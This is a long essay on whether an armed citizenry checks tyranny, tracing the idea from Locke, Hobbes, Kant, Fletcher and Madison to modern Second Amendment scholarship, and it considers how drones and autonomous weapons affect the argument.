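# The armed citizenry as a check on tyranny, and whether automated force makes it obsolete

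## What the argument claims and what it needs to be true

The armed-citizenry argument holds that an armed people is harder to tyrannise than an unarmed one. Anyone who plans to seize power unlawfully, or to abuse power they already hold, must expect armed resistance, which may be enough to deter them. The idea is old in English and American political thought. The philosopher John Locke defended the people's right to use force against rulers who betray the trust that gives them power, and James Madison, a leading framer of the United States Constitution, expected a militia of armed citizens to hold a federal army in check. Today the argument comes up mostly in disputes over American gun law, where opponents commonly answer that rifles are no use against tanks, artillery and drones. A newer doubt concerns automated force, meaning surveillance systems, drones, robots and autonomous weapons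 that do coercive work that once required soldiers and police.

Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice of the early nineteenth century, made the claim in a passage that supporters still quote. He wrote that the right to arms offers "a strong moral check against the usurpation and arbitrary power of rulers", and that even where such rulers succeed at first, arms will generally enable the people to "resist and triumph over them". Locke distinguished usurpation, which is taking power that belongs to someone else, from tyranny, which is using power beyond right. Story's passage appears in *How Does an Armed People Secure a Free State?*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute.

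Story made two predictions, one about whether an armed people would deter a usurper and one about who would win the war if deterrence failed. Deterrence works by making a usurper expect to lose more than he gains. Either prediction could be true without the other, since an armed people might deter a usurper they could not defeat. Supporters such as the Heritage Foundation also credit armed citizens with protection against foreign invasion, crime and civil unrest, but those are separate arguments with separate evidence. A case for owning guns could rest on self-defence alone even if the argument about tyranny failed.

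### Three questions that people run together

Disputes about armed citizens mix the moral question of whether a people may use force against a tyrant, the legal question of whether citizens have a right to own weapons for that purpose, and the practical question of whether owning them would work.

Locke thought people had a right to resist a tyrant by force. Immanuel Kant disagreed. He thought law and order were possible only where subjects submit to the general legislative will, and he allowed them to complain but never to actively resist. Settling this moral question would do little to show whether an armed citizenry can check tyranny, because people without weapons could have the same right to resist, and having the right doesn't mean they will succeed. The Hungarians who rose against Soviet-backed rule in 1956 may have had every right to fight, but the Soviet army crushed them.

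Most of the literature is about the legal question, and the American debate dominates it because courts, historians and campaigners have argued for generations over what the Second Amendment means by "the security of a free State". The amendment, ratified in 1791, gives a reason, "A well regulated Militia, being necessary to the security of a free State", followed by a command, "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms, shall not be infringed".

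A militia, in this sense, is a part-time force of ordinary citizens, organised and officered under law. It differs from a standing army, whose soldiers serve permanently, full time and for pay, and from a private armed group that calls itself a militia but has no legal authority. A contributor to Oxford University Press's OUPblog writes that Madison "clearly saw the militia as an agent of government". If so, Madison's check on tyranny was an organised force under officers, and it is not obvious that millions of separate gun owners would provide the same check.

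Insurrectionist theory is the view that the Second Amendment protects private arms so that citizens can resist a tyrannical government. The term began mainly as a critics' label and is now in general use. American courts have not adopted the theory. The individual right that the Supreme Court recognised in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) was a right to keep a gun for self-defence.

David Kopel, a firm supporter of gun rights, argues in a piece for the libertarian Cato Institute that the Second Amendment creates no right of revolution, because that right is inherent and universal. He also points out that the Constitution empowers Congress to call out the militia to suppress insurrections. The federal government first used this power under George Washington and John Adams, against two anti-tax risings in Pennsylvania. So a citizen might have a legal right to keep a rifle and a moral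 right to use it against a tyrant, without having any legal right to revolt.

Whether an armed citizenry can check tyranny in practice is a question of fact that neither Locke nor the Supreme Court can settle. *Limits on Gun Ownership May Result in Tyranny* (1992) contains the standard exchange. Opponents of the argument say that citizens with small arms would have no chance of defeating a modern army, so technology has made the Second Amendment's purpose obsolete. Defenders reply that history refutes this. In this form, the objection judges arms only by whether citizens could win, but arms might also check tyranny in other ways.

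### Three ways private arms could work

The most demanding version of the argument is that rebels might win outright, which requires citizens to defeat, or at least outlast, a professional force. This was more plausible when the two sides carried similar weapons. According to the economist David Friedman's *A Different Argument for the Right to Bear Arms*, the eighteenth-century reasoning was that a large militia let a country manage with a small professional army, and if that army turned on the government or the people, the militia's far greater numbers would outweigh the army's quality. Friedman thinks this solution is much less workable now, because armies have grown relative to the population and the gap between military and civilian weapons has widened. He proposes unregulated encryption as a modern Second Amendment, since he expects conflicts between the American government and its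 citizens to depend more on control of information than of weapons.

Rebels might instead lose every battle and still do enough damage that repression isn't worth it. The columnist David French defended this more modest version of the argument in *National Review*, writing that citizens need the kinds of weapons "that would make true authoritarianism too costly to attempt". The Week's *Guns will not save you from tyranny* quotes the passage in order to dispute it. French concedes that a random collection of citizens could not be expected to win head-on, so his argument survives the simple objection that they can't defeat tanks. But it does require the damage to be large enough, and foreseeable enough, to change the mind of someone who wants to rule by force.

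The remaining possibility is that resistance splits the army. Defection means soldiers, police or officials refusing orders, standing aside or changing sides. Armed resistance could encourage defection by turning a quick operation into a long and ugly one, in which troops must shoot at people like themselves and officers have time to wonder who will win. It could also discourage defection, because soldiers under fire have a strong reason to stick together. A related idea is to prevent the army from ever becoming separate from the citizenry. *How the Second Amendment Prevents Tyranny* (2018), published in the conservative online magazine The Federalist, says the founders intended the government to draw its military power from the citizens themselves, so that it could not easily turn that power against them. This idea concerns who serves in the armed forces, so it only indirectly supports keeping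 guns at home.

These routes depend on different facts. Evidence that civilians cannot beat an armoured division counts heavily against outright victory but much less against the other two. Defection can work only if the state relies on people to carry out its coercion.

### A small model of deterrence

Some arithmetic shows how the routes fit together. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

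A ruler is considering a seizure of power. Success brings a gain, G. Failure brings a loss, L, such as prison or death. Fighting costs C whichever way it ends. The probability of failure is q, and holding back is worth zero. The ruler proceeds if

(1 − q)G − qL − C > 0

If G is 100, L is 200, C is 10 and the chance of failure, q, is 0.1, the expected result is 90 − 20 − 10, or +60, and the ruler goes ahead. Rearranging the inequality shows that deterrence begins when q exceeds (G − C)/(G + L), which is 90/300, or 0.3. If q stays at 0.1 and resistance can only raise the cost of fighting, C must exceed 70, seven times its starting value, before the ruler holds back.

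| Chance of failure (q) | Ruler's expected result if C = 10 | Ruler's expected result if C = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +60 | +30 |
| 0.2 | +30 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −30 |
| 0.4 | −30 | −60 |

Rebel victory and defection both work by raising q, the chance of failure, while French's version works mainly by raising C, the cost of fighting. With these numbers, raising q by 0.1 hurts the ruler as much as raising C from 10 to 40. The effects also add up: at the higher cost, the q needed for deterrence falls from 0.3 to 0.2, so arms that could not deter the ruler through either effect alone might do so through both.

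In the model, private guns change the outcome only if they raise q past the threshold at which the ruler holds back. If courts, elections and reluctant generals already put q at 0.35, the ruler holds back with or without the guns. If q is 0.05 without private guns and 0.08 with them, the ruler proceeds in both cases. The number of rifles in a country is not enough to tell whether private guns would make that difference. They could even lower q, since some armed citizens may take the ruler's side.

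Deterrence also depends on what the ruler believes. A usurper who puts the chance of failure at 0.1 will go ahead even if the true figure is 0.4, and the citizens will then have to fight the war their weapons were supposed to prevent. A ruler who expects prosecution after leaving office may count restraint as a loss of 50 instead of zero, which raises the threshold from 0.3 to about 0.47 when C is 10. Some of the rulers with most to fear from losing power would therefore be the hardest to deter.

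The model covers only a single seizure of power, but a government can also remove liberties in small steps, none of which is worth a war to the people who suffer it. The inequality also doesn't depend on whether the ruler is a tyrant, so it applies equally to a lawful government enforcing an unpopular law.

### Piloted drones, supervised weapons and autonomous weapons

Defection depends on people who can refuse orders, so it matters which decisions a weapon leaves to a person. Drones differ in this respect, so calling a weapon a drone does little to clarify this.

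A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft that a person steers from a distance. If it is armed, the pilot is out of danger but still has to decide to fire, so the pilot can prevent the attack by doing nothing.

A supervised weapon can pick out and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Specialists describe that person as "on the loop", and an operator who must approve each attack as "in the loop". An operator in the loop can prevent an attack by doing nothing, but a supervisor on the loop who freezes or quietly disapproves lets it happen.

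The Pentagon's 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Supervised weapons fall under this definition, because an operator's power to override them does not change what they can do unaided. The Pentagon has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An example is a missile that steers itself towards a tank the operator has chosen.

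How autonomous a weapon is depends on orders as well as engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American arms company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final decision on each target. If only a rule like this keeps a person in the decision, a government could remove that person by changing the rule.

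American policy does not forbid that either. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the Pentagon's directive does not require a human in the loop, contrary to a common belief. It asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that, as Just Security notes, has no agreed definition. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, prefer to ask how autonomous a weapon is, since autonomy comes in degrees. The Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in guns, which the Pentagon fielded in the 1980s, can already detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. Horowitz and Kahn also distinguish weapons from software that recommends targets to commanders but leaves people to decide whether to attack.

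In September 2026, a United Nations expert group described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari observes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the emphasis on capability could bring in sensors and software that only might contribute to an attack.

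The text also has limited bearing on the use of force at home because it covers only international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had covered all international law, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. The International Committee of the Red Cross had warned the month before, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), that autonomous weapons built to target people might come to be used in law enforcement. It thought such use would probably be incompatible with human rights law, which permits force only as a last resort.

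The United Nations wording leaves another gap because it requires loss of life. A machine that picked people out of a crowd and fired tear gas at them would fall outside it if the machine could not kill. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* would cover that machine because it extends to non-lethal force. Neither would cover an unarmed drone that followed a protester home, however little human direction the drone needed.

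## The right of resistance and the militia, from Locke to Madison

The idea that armed citizens can stop a tyrant grew out of two older disputes. Philosophers argued over whether subjects may ever fight their rulers, and political writers argued over whether a free country should rely on professional soldiers or its own citizens. Locke shaped much of what Americans came to believe about resistance, but he wrote little about soldiers.

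Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* appeared in 1690, soon after the revolution of 1688 drove James II from the English throne. It argues that rulers hold power on trust. People set up a government to protect their property, which for Locke includes their lives and liberties as well as their possessions. They give rulers power only for that purpose, and a ruler who uses it for another breaks that trust.

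In his chapter on tyranny, Locke applies the right of resistance to officials of every rank. An officer with a warrant may arrest a man in the street, but if he breaks into the man's house to do it, which the law forbids, the man may resist him as he would a robber. Locke sees no reason to exempt a king. If anything, a king who exceeds his authority does worse, because people have trusted him with more.

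Locke allows people to use force only against unlawful force, and only where they cannot go to law instead, so working courts remove most of the justification for fighting. He imagines a robber who draws a sword on the highway and demands a purse with less than a shilling in it. The victim may kill the robber, because no court could restore the victim's life. If another man takes £100 for safekeeping and refuses to give it back, the victim may not hurt him, even though the loss is far greater, because a court can restore the money.

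### How a government dissolves itself

The last chapter of Locke's Second Treatise distinguishes the end of a society from the end of a government. A society usually ends through foreign conquest, which scatters its members. A government can dissolve while the society survives, and the people may then set up a new government.

Locke argues that a government dissolves when someone changes the legislature without authority, since the legislature is what makes a people a single body. A prince does this if he rules by his own will instead of the laws, stops the legislature from meeting or debating freely, alters elections without the people's consent, or delivers the country to a foreign power. He also dissolves the government if he abandons his office and leaves the laws unenforced. The government also dissolves if either the prince or the legislature breaks the people's trust by trying to seize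 their lives, liberties or estates. Bribing representatives and fixing elections also breach that trust.

In each case the rulers have ended their own authority, so people who then resist are not overthrowing a lawful government. Locke applies the word "rebel" to the rulers instead. The word comes from the Latin *rebellare*, to bring back war, and he thinks it fits whoever brings force back into a society that had replaced force with law.

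Locke argues that the people may resist before tyranny is complete. They have a right to prevent it as well as to escape from it, since otherwise they would have to become slaves before they could defend their freedom. To prevent tyranny, though, they must judge what rulers intend, and Locke's test is whether "a long train of abuses" all points the same way. He compares the people to passengers whose captain keeps returning to a course for Algiers, then notorious for its slave markets, whenever storms and leaks have forced him off it.

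### Who may judge

Locke holds that "the people shall be judge" of whether their rulers have broken their trust, just as anyone who appoints a deputy may judge the deputy's work. If the ruler rejects their verdict, no court on earth has authority over both sides, and the people can only "appeal to heaven". Locke takes the idea from the biblical story of Jephthah, who called on God to judge between the Israelites and the Ammonites and then led his army into battle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy* explains that, in practice, the appeal means taking up arms and letting God judge who is right.

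Locke lets each person judge whether the time has come to fight. But the power that rulers forfeit goes back to the community as a whole, and he doesn't explain how a community without a working legislature would reach a decision. That judgment is harder still because an illegal act is not always evidence of tyranny. Locke allows a ruler to act without legal authority, and even against the law, when the public good requires it, for example by pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading.

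Locke expected critics to say that a right of resistance invites constant rebellion. He replied that badly treated people rebel whatever they are told, even if their rulers are said to descend from Jupiter. He also thought most people put up with a great deal of bad government before they rebel, and noted that the English had always returned to government by king, Lords and Commons. A few troublemakers, he argued, can't bring down a government unless the wider public shares their grievance. If civil war did follow, Locke blamed whoever had attacked the people's rights, just as we blame robbers for the bloodshed when honest men fight back.

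Locke also thought the doctrine would prevent rebellion, because the people most tempted to use unlawful force are those already in power, and the best way to stop them is to show them the danger of doing so. This is already an argument from deterrence, though it doesn't depend on who owns weapons. Whether the public is as patient as he believed is a factual question, and his evidence came mostly from English history.

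### Hobbes and Kant against a right to rebel

Thomas Hobbes had rejected any such right forty years earlier. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of his *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that a sovereign cannot break the founding agreement because he is not a party to it. The subjects covenant only with one another to obey him. If he had also made a promise, some subjects would say he had broken it and others would deny it. With no judge to settle the dispute, they would return to the fighting they had set up a sovereign to escape. He adds that the worst any government does to the people in general is "scarce sensible" compared with the miseries of civil war.

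Hobbes argued that whoever controls the militia, by which he meant all of a country's armed forces, is sovereign for that reason alone. He blamed the English Civil War on the belief that king, Lords and Commons could divide the powers of government between them.

Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), calls the prohibition on rebellion absolute, even when the ruler has governed tyrannically. If the people and the ruler disagree about whether he has broken the contract, Kant asks, "who is to decide which side is right?" He argues that a decision would require another head above the head of state, and then a third to judge between those two. He also argues that a constitution that permitted its own overthrow would contradict itself. He notes that the English leaders of 1688 pretended James II had abdicated rather than claim a right to depose him.

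Kant suspects that success distorts our judgment of revolutions. If the Swiss, Dutch and English revolutions had failed, he says, readers of history would think their now-celebrated leaders had deserved execution. He also argues that a people that has destroyed its constitution can no longer act as one, and instead breaks into factions that wrong each other.

Kant left subjects some ways to object. They could criticise the government in print, which he called "freedom of the pen". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, he also accepted that a parliament may refuse to fund the government, and he limited the citizen's duty of obedience to what does not conflict with "inner morality". The same entry lists the abolition of standing armies among his conditions for lasting peace. He did not object to citizens training voluntarily to defend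 their country against attack. So one can favour citizen soldiers while denying that they may ever turn their weapons on the government.

Locke could accept that nobody stands above both people and ruler, but he thought it absurd to conclude that the people must submit to anything, like Ulysses' companions waiting quietly in the Cyclops's cave to be eaten. Later history also counts against Hobbes's judgment that civil war is worse than oppressive government. The Khmer Rouge government killed about a fifth of Cambodia's people in under four years, which few civil wars have matched. Kant's point about factions is harder to answer, because it concerns what would happen in practice. An armed but divided people may fight itself, and Locke does not explain how the people would organise.

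### Citizen soldiers and standing armies

Locke also says little about what weapons the people would use. He mocks the royalist William Barclay for allowing subjects to resist a king only with reverence. Locke argues that a man who meets a sword with only a shield will soon lose, so anyone who may resist "must be allowed to strike". Elsewhere he remarks that people who submit to an absolute ruler "have disarmed themselves, and armed him", but he is describing the surrender of political power rather than weapons. Other writers, whom historians call republicans, worked out who should hold the weapons.

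Niccolò Machiavelli, an official of the Florentine republic in the early sixteenth century, argued that a state that hires its soldiers is at their mercy, and that Rome and Sparta stayed free because their citizens did the fighting. Florence let him raise a militia in 1506. In 1512 Spanish veterans defeated it at Prato, and the Medici family took back the city.

James Harrington argued in *Oceana* (1656) that whoever owns the land that feeds an army will control the army. A king or a few nobles will rule if they own most of the land, but if many small farmers own it, they can support themselves under arms, and nobody can easily govern against them. Harrington therefore wanted a law to limit the size of estates as well as a citizen militia.

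The Scottish politician Andrew Fletcher, in *A Discourse of Government With Relation to Militias* (1698), described how most of Europe had lost its liberty. For about eleven hundred years, he wrote, kings had no standing armies. Barons held land from the king, and vassals held land from the barons in return for military service. Since the vassals depended more on the barons than on the king, the king lacked the force to crush his nobles, and they had no reason to destroy the monarchy.

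In Fletcher's account, this arrangement collapsed around 1500 without anyone intending it. Printing and the revival of ancient learning spread new tastes, and the compass opened sea routes to the luxuries of Asia and America. The barons went into debt to buy them and began to take money from their vassals instead of military service. Kings hired soldiers to replace the vassals. Gunpowder then made war a matter of long sieges, which gave kings a pretext to keep permanent garrisons. Fletcher cites Charles, Duke of Burgundy, who asked his subjects to pay for 800 lances, small units of cavalry. They granted 120,000 crowns a year, and he soon raised it to 500,000.

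Fletcher concluded that a parliament's control of taxes cannot protect it from a standing army, because "he that is armed is always master of the purse" of anyone who is not. He also defined tyranny more broadly than Locke, who held that a ruler becomes a tyrant through his actions. Fletcher counted every government as tyrannical if its constitution lacked a sufficient security against arbitrary power, even if the ruler behaved well. His history is weak on one point, because the barons' dependants held the arms he admired, and although these may have protected the barons from the king, it is less clear what protected the rest of the population from the barons.

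William III wanted to keep his army after making peace with France in 1697, and John Trenchard and Walter Moyle replied with a pamphlet arguing that a standing army is inconsistent with a free government. A collection from Liberty Fund (2020) reprints it with answers by John Somers, William's lord chancellor, and by Daniel Defoe, who argued that an army was safe as long as Parliament consented to it. Parliament cut the army sharply over the next two years but did not abolish it, and Britain ended up close to Defoe's position.

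The English Bill of Rights of 1689 made a peacetime standing army unlawful without Parliament's consent. It also declared that Protestant subjects could keep weapons to defend themselves, if these were "suitable to their conditions" and the law allowed them. Protestants had complained that James II disarmed them while arming Catholics. The clause excluded Catholics, tied the arms a person could have to social rank, and allowed Parliament to regulate them. Historians still dispute how far it created an individual right.

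In his *Commentaries* (1765–69), from which most early American lawyers learned English law, William Blackstone traced the right in this clause to "the natural right of resistance and self-preservation". He listed having arms as the last of five supporting rights that protect life, liberty and property. He also quoted Locke on the people's power to remove a legislature, but refused to treat that power as law under any existing government. Blackstone thought soldiers should serve for short terms and "live intermixed with the people", without separate camps or barracks. An eighteenth-century critic quoted this rule in a passage included in the University of Chicago Press's *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 12*, and complained that British soldiers in fact enlisted for life and that the army had grown from 5,000 men under Charles II to nearly 50,000.

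### Madison's arithmetic

The American Constitution of 1787 let Congress raise an army and organise the militia, and its opponents, the Anti-Federalists, feared that these powers could lead to military despotism. Madison and Alexander Hamilton answered them in newspaper essays signed "Publius". In *The Federalist 46* (1788), Madison dismissed the danger as a fantasy, since the people would have to elect traitors for years and keep paying for the army meant to enslave them. He then supposed that it had happened anyway and estimated the size of the forces on each side.

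Madison wrote that no country can support a standing army larger than a hundredth of its population, or a twenty-fifth of those able to bear arms. For the United States, that meant at most 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. They would face a militia of "near half a million", 17 to 20 times their number.

Madison's figures imply a population of 2.5 to 3 million, with 625,000 to 750,000 able to fight, so he did not count every able-bodied man as a militiaman. The first census, in 1790, counted 3.9 million people, about 700,000 of them enslaved. Excluding them leaves 3.2 million, slightly above the top of his range.

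Besides their numbers, Madison argued, the militiamen would have officers from their own ranks and would be led by state governments "possessing their affections and confidence". European governments were afraid to trust their people with arms, he observed, and with arms alone those people might be able to free themselves. If they also had local governments of their own choosing and militia officers loyal to those governments, he was sure that every tyranny in Europe would fall.

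Madison expected fighting to come only after other forms of resistance. People would first refuse to cooperate with federal officers, and state governors and legislatures would obstruct them. If the threat grew, the states would write to one another and plan a common resistance, as the colonies had done against Britain.

In *The Federalist 28* (1787), Hamilton argues that state governments would help citizens resist federal tyranny. If representatives betray the people, he says, nothing is left but the "original right of self-defence". Where a country has only one government, its citizens have to "rush tumultuously to arms", without a plan or resources, and a usurper who looks like the lawful authority can often crush them before they organise. State legislatures would see the danger earlier and could raise forces together. The size of the country would also help, because an army that put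 down one state would have to leave it to fight the next. He also expected the people to use the federal government against a tyrannical state. Much of the essay defends using troops against insurrections.

This partly answers Kant, because an elected legislature can investigate, debate and vote on whether the federal government has broken its trust, and a crowd of gun owners cannot. Hobbes would have objected to the remedy because it gives one country two armed authorities. In 1861 eleven states organised armies against the federal government to preserve slavery, and most of the other states fought on the federal side. Madison had assumed that a real usurpation would unite the states, and did not consider what would happen if they disagreed about which side was the usurper.

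The essays are also inconsistent about how well a militia fights. Madison pointed to the victory over Britain as evidence that regular troops could not conquer an armed people. But according to the University of Louisville's *On Standing Armies and Militias*, Publius held that only a professional army can defeat a professional army, and that the Americans would have lost the war with militias alone. Madison could fairly reply that his militia would outnumber the regulars 17 to one, but the outcome would still depend heavily on how well the men were trained.

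### The quarrel over a select militia

In *The Federalist 29* (1788), Hamilton wrote that trying to drill the whole militia would be "as futile as it would be injurious", because military skill takes time to acquire and the country would lose a great deal of labour. For most citizens, he would settle for seeing that they had proper weapons and assembling them once or twice a year to check. He wanted to reserve serious training for a select corps of moderate size. This corps would reduce the need for a standing army, and if an army did exist, it would face citizens almost as skilled as its own soldiers.

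Anti-Federalists feared that such a corps, made up of the young and eager, might become the government's instrument while everyone else lost the habit of using arms. One of them, writing as the Federal Farmer, insisted that "the whole body of the people always possess arms" and learn to use them. Hamilton found the fear absurd because the men of the select corps would be sons, brothers and neighbours who lived among other citizens, and the states would appoint their officers.

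A militia that includes everyone is hard to turn against the people, but it will probably fight badly. A small trained force fights better, but the more it trains apart from other citizens, the more it resembles the army it was supposed to replace.

### Madison's ratio today

The United States now has about 342 million people and 1.3 million troops on active duty. Federal law still defines a militia made up mainly of able-bodied men aged 17 to 44. There are roughly 60 million men of that age, including those who are unfit or ineligible.

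| | Madison's estimate, 1788 | United States today |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 2.5–3 million (implied) | about 342 million |
| Largest army at 1 per cent | 25,000–30,000 | about 3.4 million |
| Militia | nearly 500,000 | about 60 million |
| Militiamen per soldier, largest army | 17–20 | about 18 |
| Actual army | under 1,000 | about 1.3 million |
| Militiamen per soldier, actual army | over 500 | about 46 |

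Adding some 800,000 members of the reserves and the National Guard to the federal side lowers the last figure to about 29. Even then, the militia would outnumber federal forces by a larger ratio than Madison claimed. About a third of American adults, more than 80 million people, own a gun, so counting gun owners instead of men of militia age would not weaken this part of his case.

Madison's one per cent limit was less sound. Nearly nine per cent of Americans were in uniform by 1945, and more than 1.5 per cent were in 1968, without full mobilisation. Today's forces are below his limit because Congress has chosen to keep them that size. Madison's belief that Americans would not tolerate a large permanent military held true for about a century and a half, according to Kopel's commentary on *Federalist No. 46*.

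His other assumptions are less true today. Militiamen and soldiers in 1788 carried similar muskets, while today's armed forces have weapons that civilians cannot own or could not operate. The 60 million men have no common training and no officers. State governments still exist, but they depend heavily on federal money. Kopel argues that Southern states gave up their formal resistance to school desegregation after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 cut off education funds to segregated schools, and that the occasional use of federal troops mattered less. The dispute is also a problem for Madison's argument because the states were defending the oppression of their own citizens.

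### The decline of the militia

Henry Knox, the first secretary of war, gave Congress a plan in 1790 to make the militia a serious force. In *Organization of the Militia*, he reasoned that if the country rejected a standing army as hostile to liberty, it needed a well-constituted militia instead. Men of 18 to 20 would train in camps every year, and older men would form a main body and a reserve. Congress thought the plan too expensive.

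Congress passed two Militia Acts in 1792. One let the president call out the militia against invasion and insurrection, which Washington soon did during the Whiskey Rebellion. The other required free, able-bodied white men from 18 to 45 to enrol in the militia and supply their own musket, bayonet and ammunition. But Congress set no penalty for failing to comply and left enforcement to the states. Many states did little, and a large number of men never bought a musket.

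The militia proved unreliable in the War of 1812. In 1812, New York militiamen refused to cross into Canada to support regular troops who were losing a battle within sight of them. In 1814, the British scattered a mostly militia force outside Washington and burned the capital. The governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut declined to hand over their militias for a war they opposed. Madison had wanted the states to have this kind of independence, but in this case it hampered a lawful war.

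In 1833, as the militia was declining, Story praised armed citizens as a check on arbitrary rulers but warned that Americans were showing "a growing indifference to any system of militia discipline" and wanted to be rid of its burdens. He found it hard to see how the people could stay "duly armed without some organization". Supporters of private gun ownership quote the praise far more often than the warning.

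Militia musters had by then become an annual nuisance and were often drunken, and fines for missing them fell hardest on poor men. Massachusetts ended compulsory service in 1840, and several other states followed within the decade. Volunteer companies took over the militia's remaining duties. In 1903 Congress turned these companies into the modern National Guard, with federal money, equipment and standards, and laws of 1916 and 1933 tied the Guard more closely to the army. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1990 that Congress may send Guard units abroad for training without a governor's consent. Most other able-bodied men of militia age belong to what federal law calls the "unorganized militia", which has no officers, holds no drills and does not require anyone to own a weapon.

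## The modern case for privately held guns as a deterrent

With the old militia gone, modern defenders of the armed citizenry as a check on tyranny rely on guns that people keep at home. Their case took shape in American law reviews. In 1983 Don Kates, a lawyer who had worked in the civil rights movement, argued that the Second Amendment gives individuals a right to own guns. At the time, most law professors either ignored the amendment or thought it protected only state militias. A wave of scholarship followed, and *The Second Amendment*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, dates the breakthrough to Levinson's *The Embarrassing Second Amendment* (1989).

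Sanford Levinson was an unlikely ally because he belonged to the American Civil Liberties Union and supported gun control. He suspected that scholars like himself ignored the Second Amendment because they feared what it might mean. He borrowed from free speech theory the idea that a free press has a "checking value" because it exposes official wrongdoing, and suggested that an armed population might be the ultimate check in a republic. Lawyers who thought the amendment protected state militias already accepted that armed states could check the national government. Levinson added citizens as a third force that could resist both, "however futile that might appear as a practical matter".

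Levinson did not think privately held guns entirely futile as a deterrent. Chinese troops had just crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square, and a board member of the National Rifle Association had written that China's rulers would hardly have dared to do so if all citizens kept arms. Levinson thought it silly to reply that small arms are useless against a nuclear-armed state, because British and Israeli weapons had proved almost irrelevant in Northern Ireland and the occupied territories. He argued that a government can suppress a demonstration more easily if it doesn't have to expect casualties among its own soldiers and officials.

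His examples support only part of this. The Irish Republican Army killed hundreds of British soldiers and made Northern Ireland expensive to govern, but it did not drive Britain out. The Palestinian uprising of the late 1980s relied mainly on strikes, demonstrations and stones, so little of its effect on Israel came from guns. In Beijing, crowds did kill some soldiers, and the Chinese government used those deaths to justify the crackdown.

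Levinson was also more interested in what the founders believed than in whether they were right. In a footnote he mentions the historian Edmund Morgan's view that armed farmers neither fought well nor did much to protect popular liberty, but he sets it aside as a separate question. He argues mainly for consistency. Judges protect free speech and the rights of criminal defendants despite the harm to society, so he asks why harm should count so heavily against the right to arms. This may be a good reason to respect the right, but it doesn't show that guns deter tyrants.

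### One right against robbers and rulers

Nelson Lund, a law professor at George Mason University, argues in *The Right to Arms and the American Philosophy of Freedom* (2016) that shooting a robber and resisting a tyrant are two uses of a single right of self-preservation. He takes this from Locke, who justified both in the same way, and from Blackstone, who did not distinguish between oppression by criminals and by governments. If they were right, a pistol bought for protection against burglars already serves the Second Amendment's political purpose.

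Lund also thinks owning guns improves the owners. He argues that people who take responsibility for their own safety become more self-reliant and less willing to trade liberty for promises of security. He suggests that high schools might require basic skill with small arms for a diploma. But he concedes that state militias would now be a much weaker counterweight to federal forces than they were in the eighteenth century, and he does not want to revive them.

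Deterring a government with privately held guns requires more coordination than deterring a burglar. A homeowner can usually tell that a burglar has broken in and can act alone, whereas resistance to a government needs thousands of people who agree that it has become tyrannical and trust one another to fight.

Other scholars defended the individual-right reading of the Second Amendment against rival readings. Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, named it the "Standard Model" in 1995. That year, he and Kates argued that the states' rights reading would have more alarming results than their own, because under it a state could claim a constitutional right to military forces outside federal control. In 2004 Randy Barnett, a libertarian legal scholar, replied to critics who thought the right had lapsed along with the militia, arguing that it had never depended on service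 in an organised force.

Kates made a bolder claim about deterrence in 1997, when he and Daniel Polsby argued that strict civilian gun laws make a government more likely to commit genocide. He still accepted some gun regulation, and Levinson quotes his complaint about the gun lobby's "obnoxious habit" of attacking every gun law on constitutional grounds.

### Insurance against a rare disaster

The best-known judicial statement of the argument is Judge Alex Kozinski's dissent in *Silveira v. Lockyer* (2003), a case in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Three of the court's judges had upheld California's assault weapons law and ruled that the Second Amendment gives individuals no right to own guns. Kozinski dissented when the full court declined to rehear the case. Born in Romania to Holocaust survivors, he called the amendment "a doomsday provision" for times when all other rights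 have failed. He described a government that refuses to stand for re-election and silences protesters, while the courts are too frightened to object or cannot find anyone to enforce their orders. He wrote that this might be improbable, but that facing it unprepared is "a mistake a free people get to make only once".

Kozinski's argument can hold even if American tyranny seems remote, because insurance against an unlikely disaster can be worth buying. But the number of deaths that private guns cause also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they cause 10,000 extra deaths a year and that a murderous tyranny would kill 10 million people. Guns would then save more lives than they take only if they cut the yearly chance of such a tyranny by more than 1 in 1,000. If that chance is only 1 in 10,000 without private guns, even guns that prevented tyranny completely would save an average of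 1,000 lives a year, a tenth of the number they take.

Kozinski could answer that liberty has value beyond the lives saved, or that the disaster could be larger. But unlike fire insurance, which pays out whenever the house burns down, guns help only if they stop or weaken the tyrant.

As historical evidence, Kozinski cited Florida slave patrols that searched black people's homes for weapons, and he observed that Nat Turner's few dozen rebels were easier to suppress than four million armed slaves would have been. He argued that many of the last century's mass murders might have been avoided or reduced if each victim had owned a rifle and twenty bullets. He wrote that if a few hundred fighters in the Warsaw Ghetto could hold out for almost a month with a handful of weapons, Germany could not so easily have herded six million armed Jews into cattle cars.

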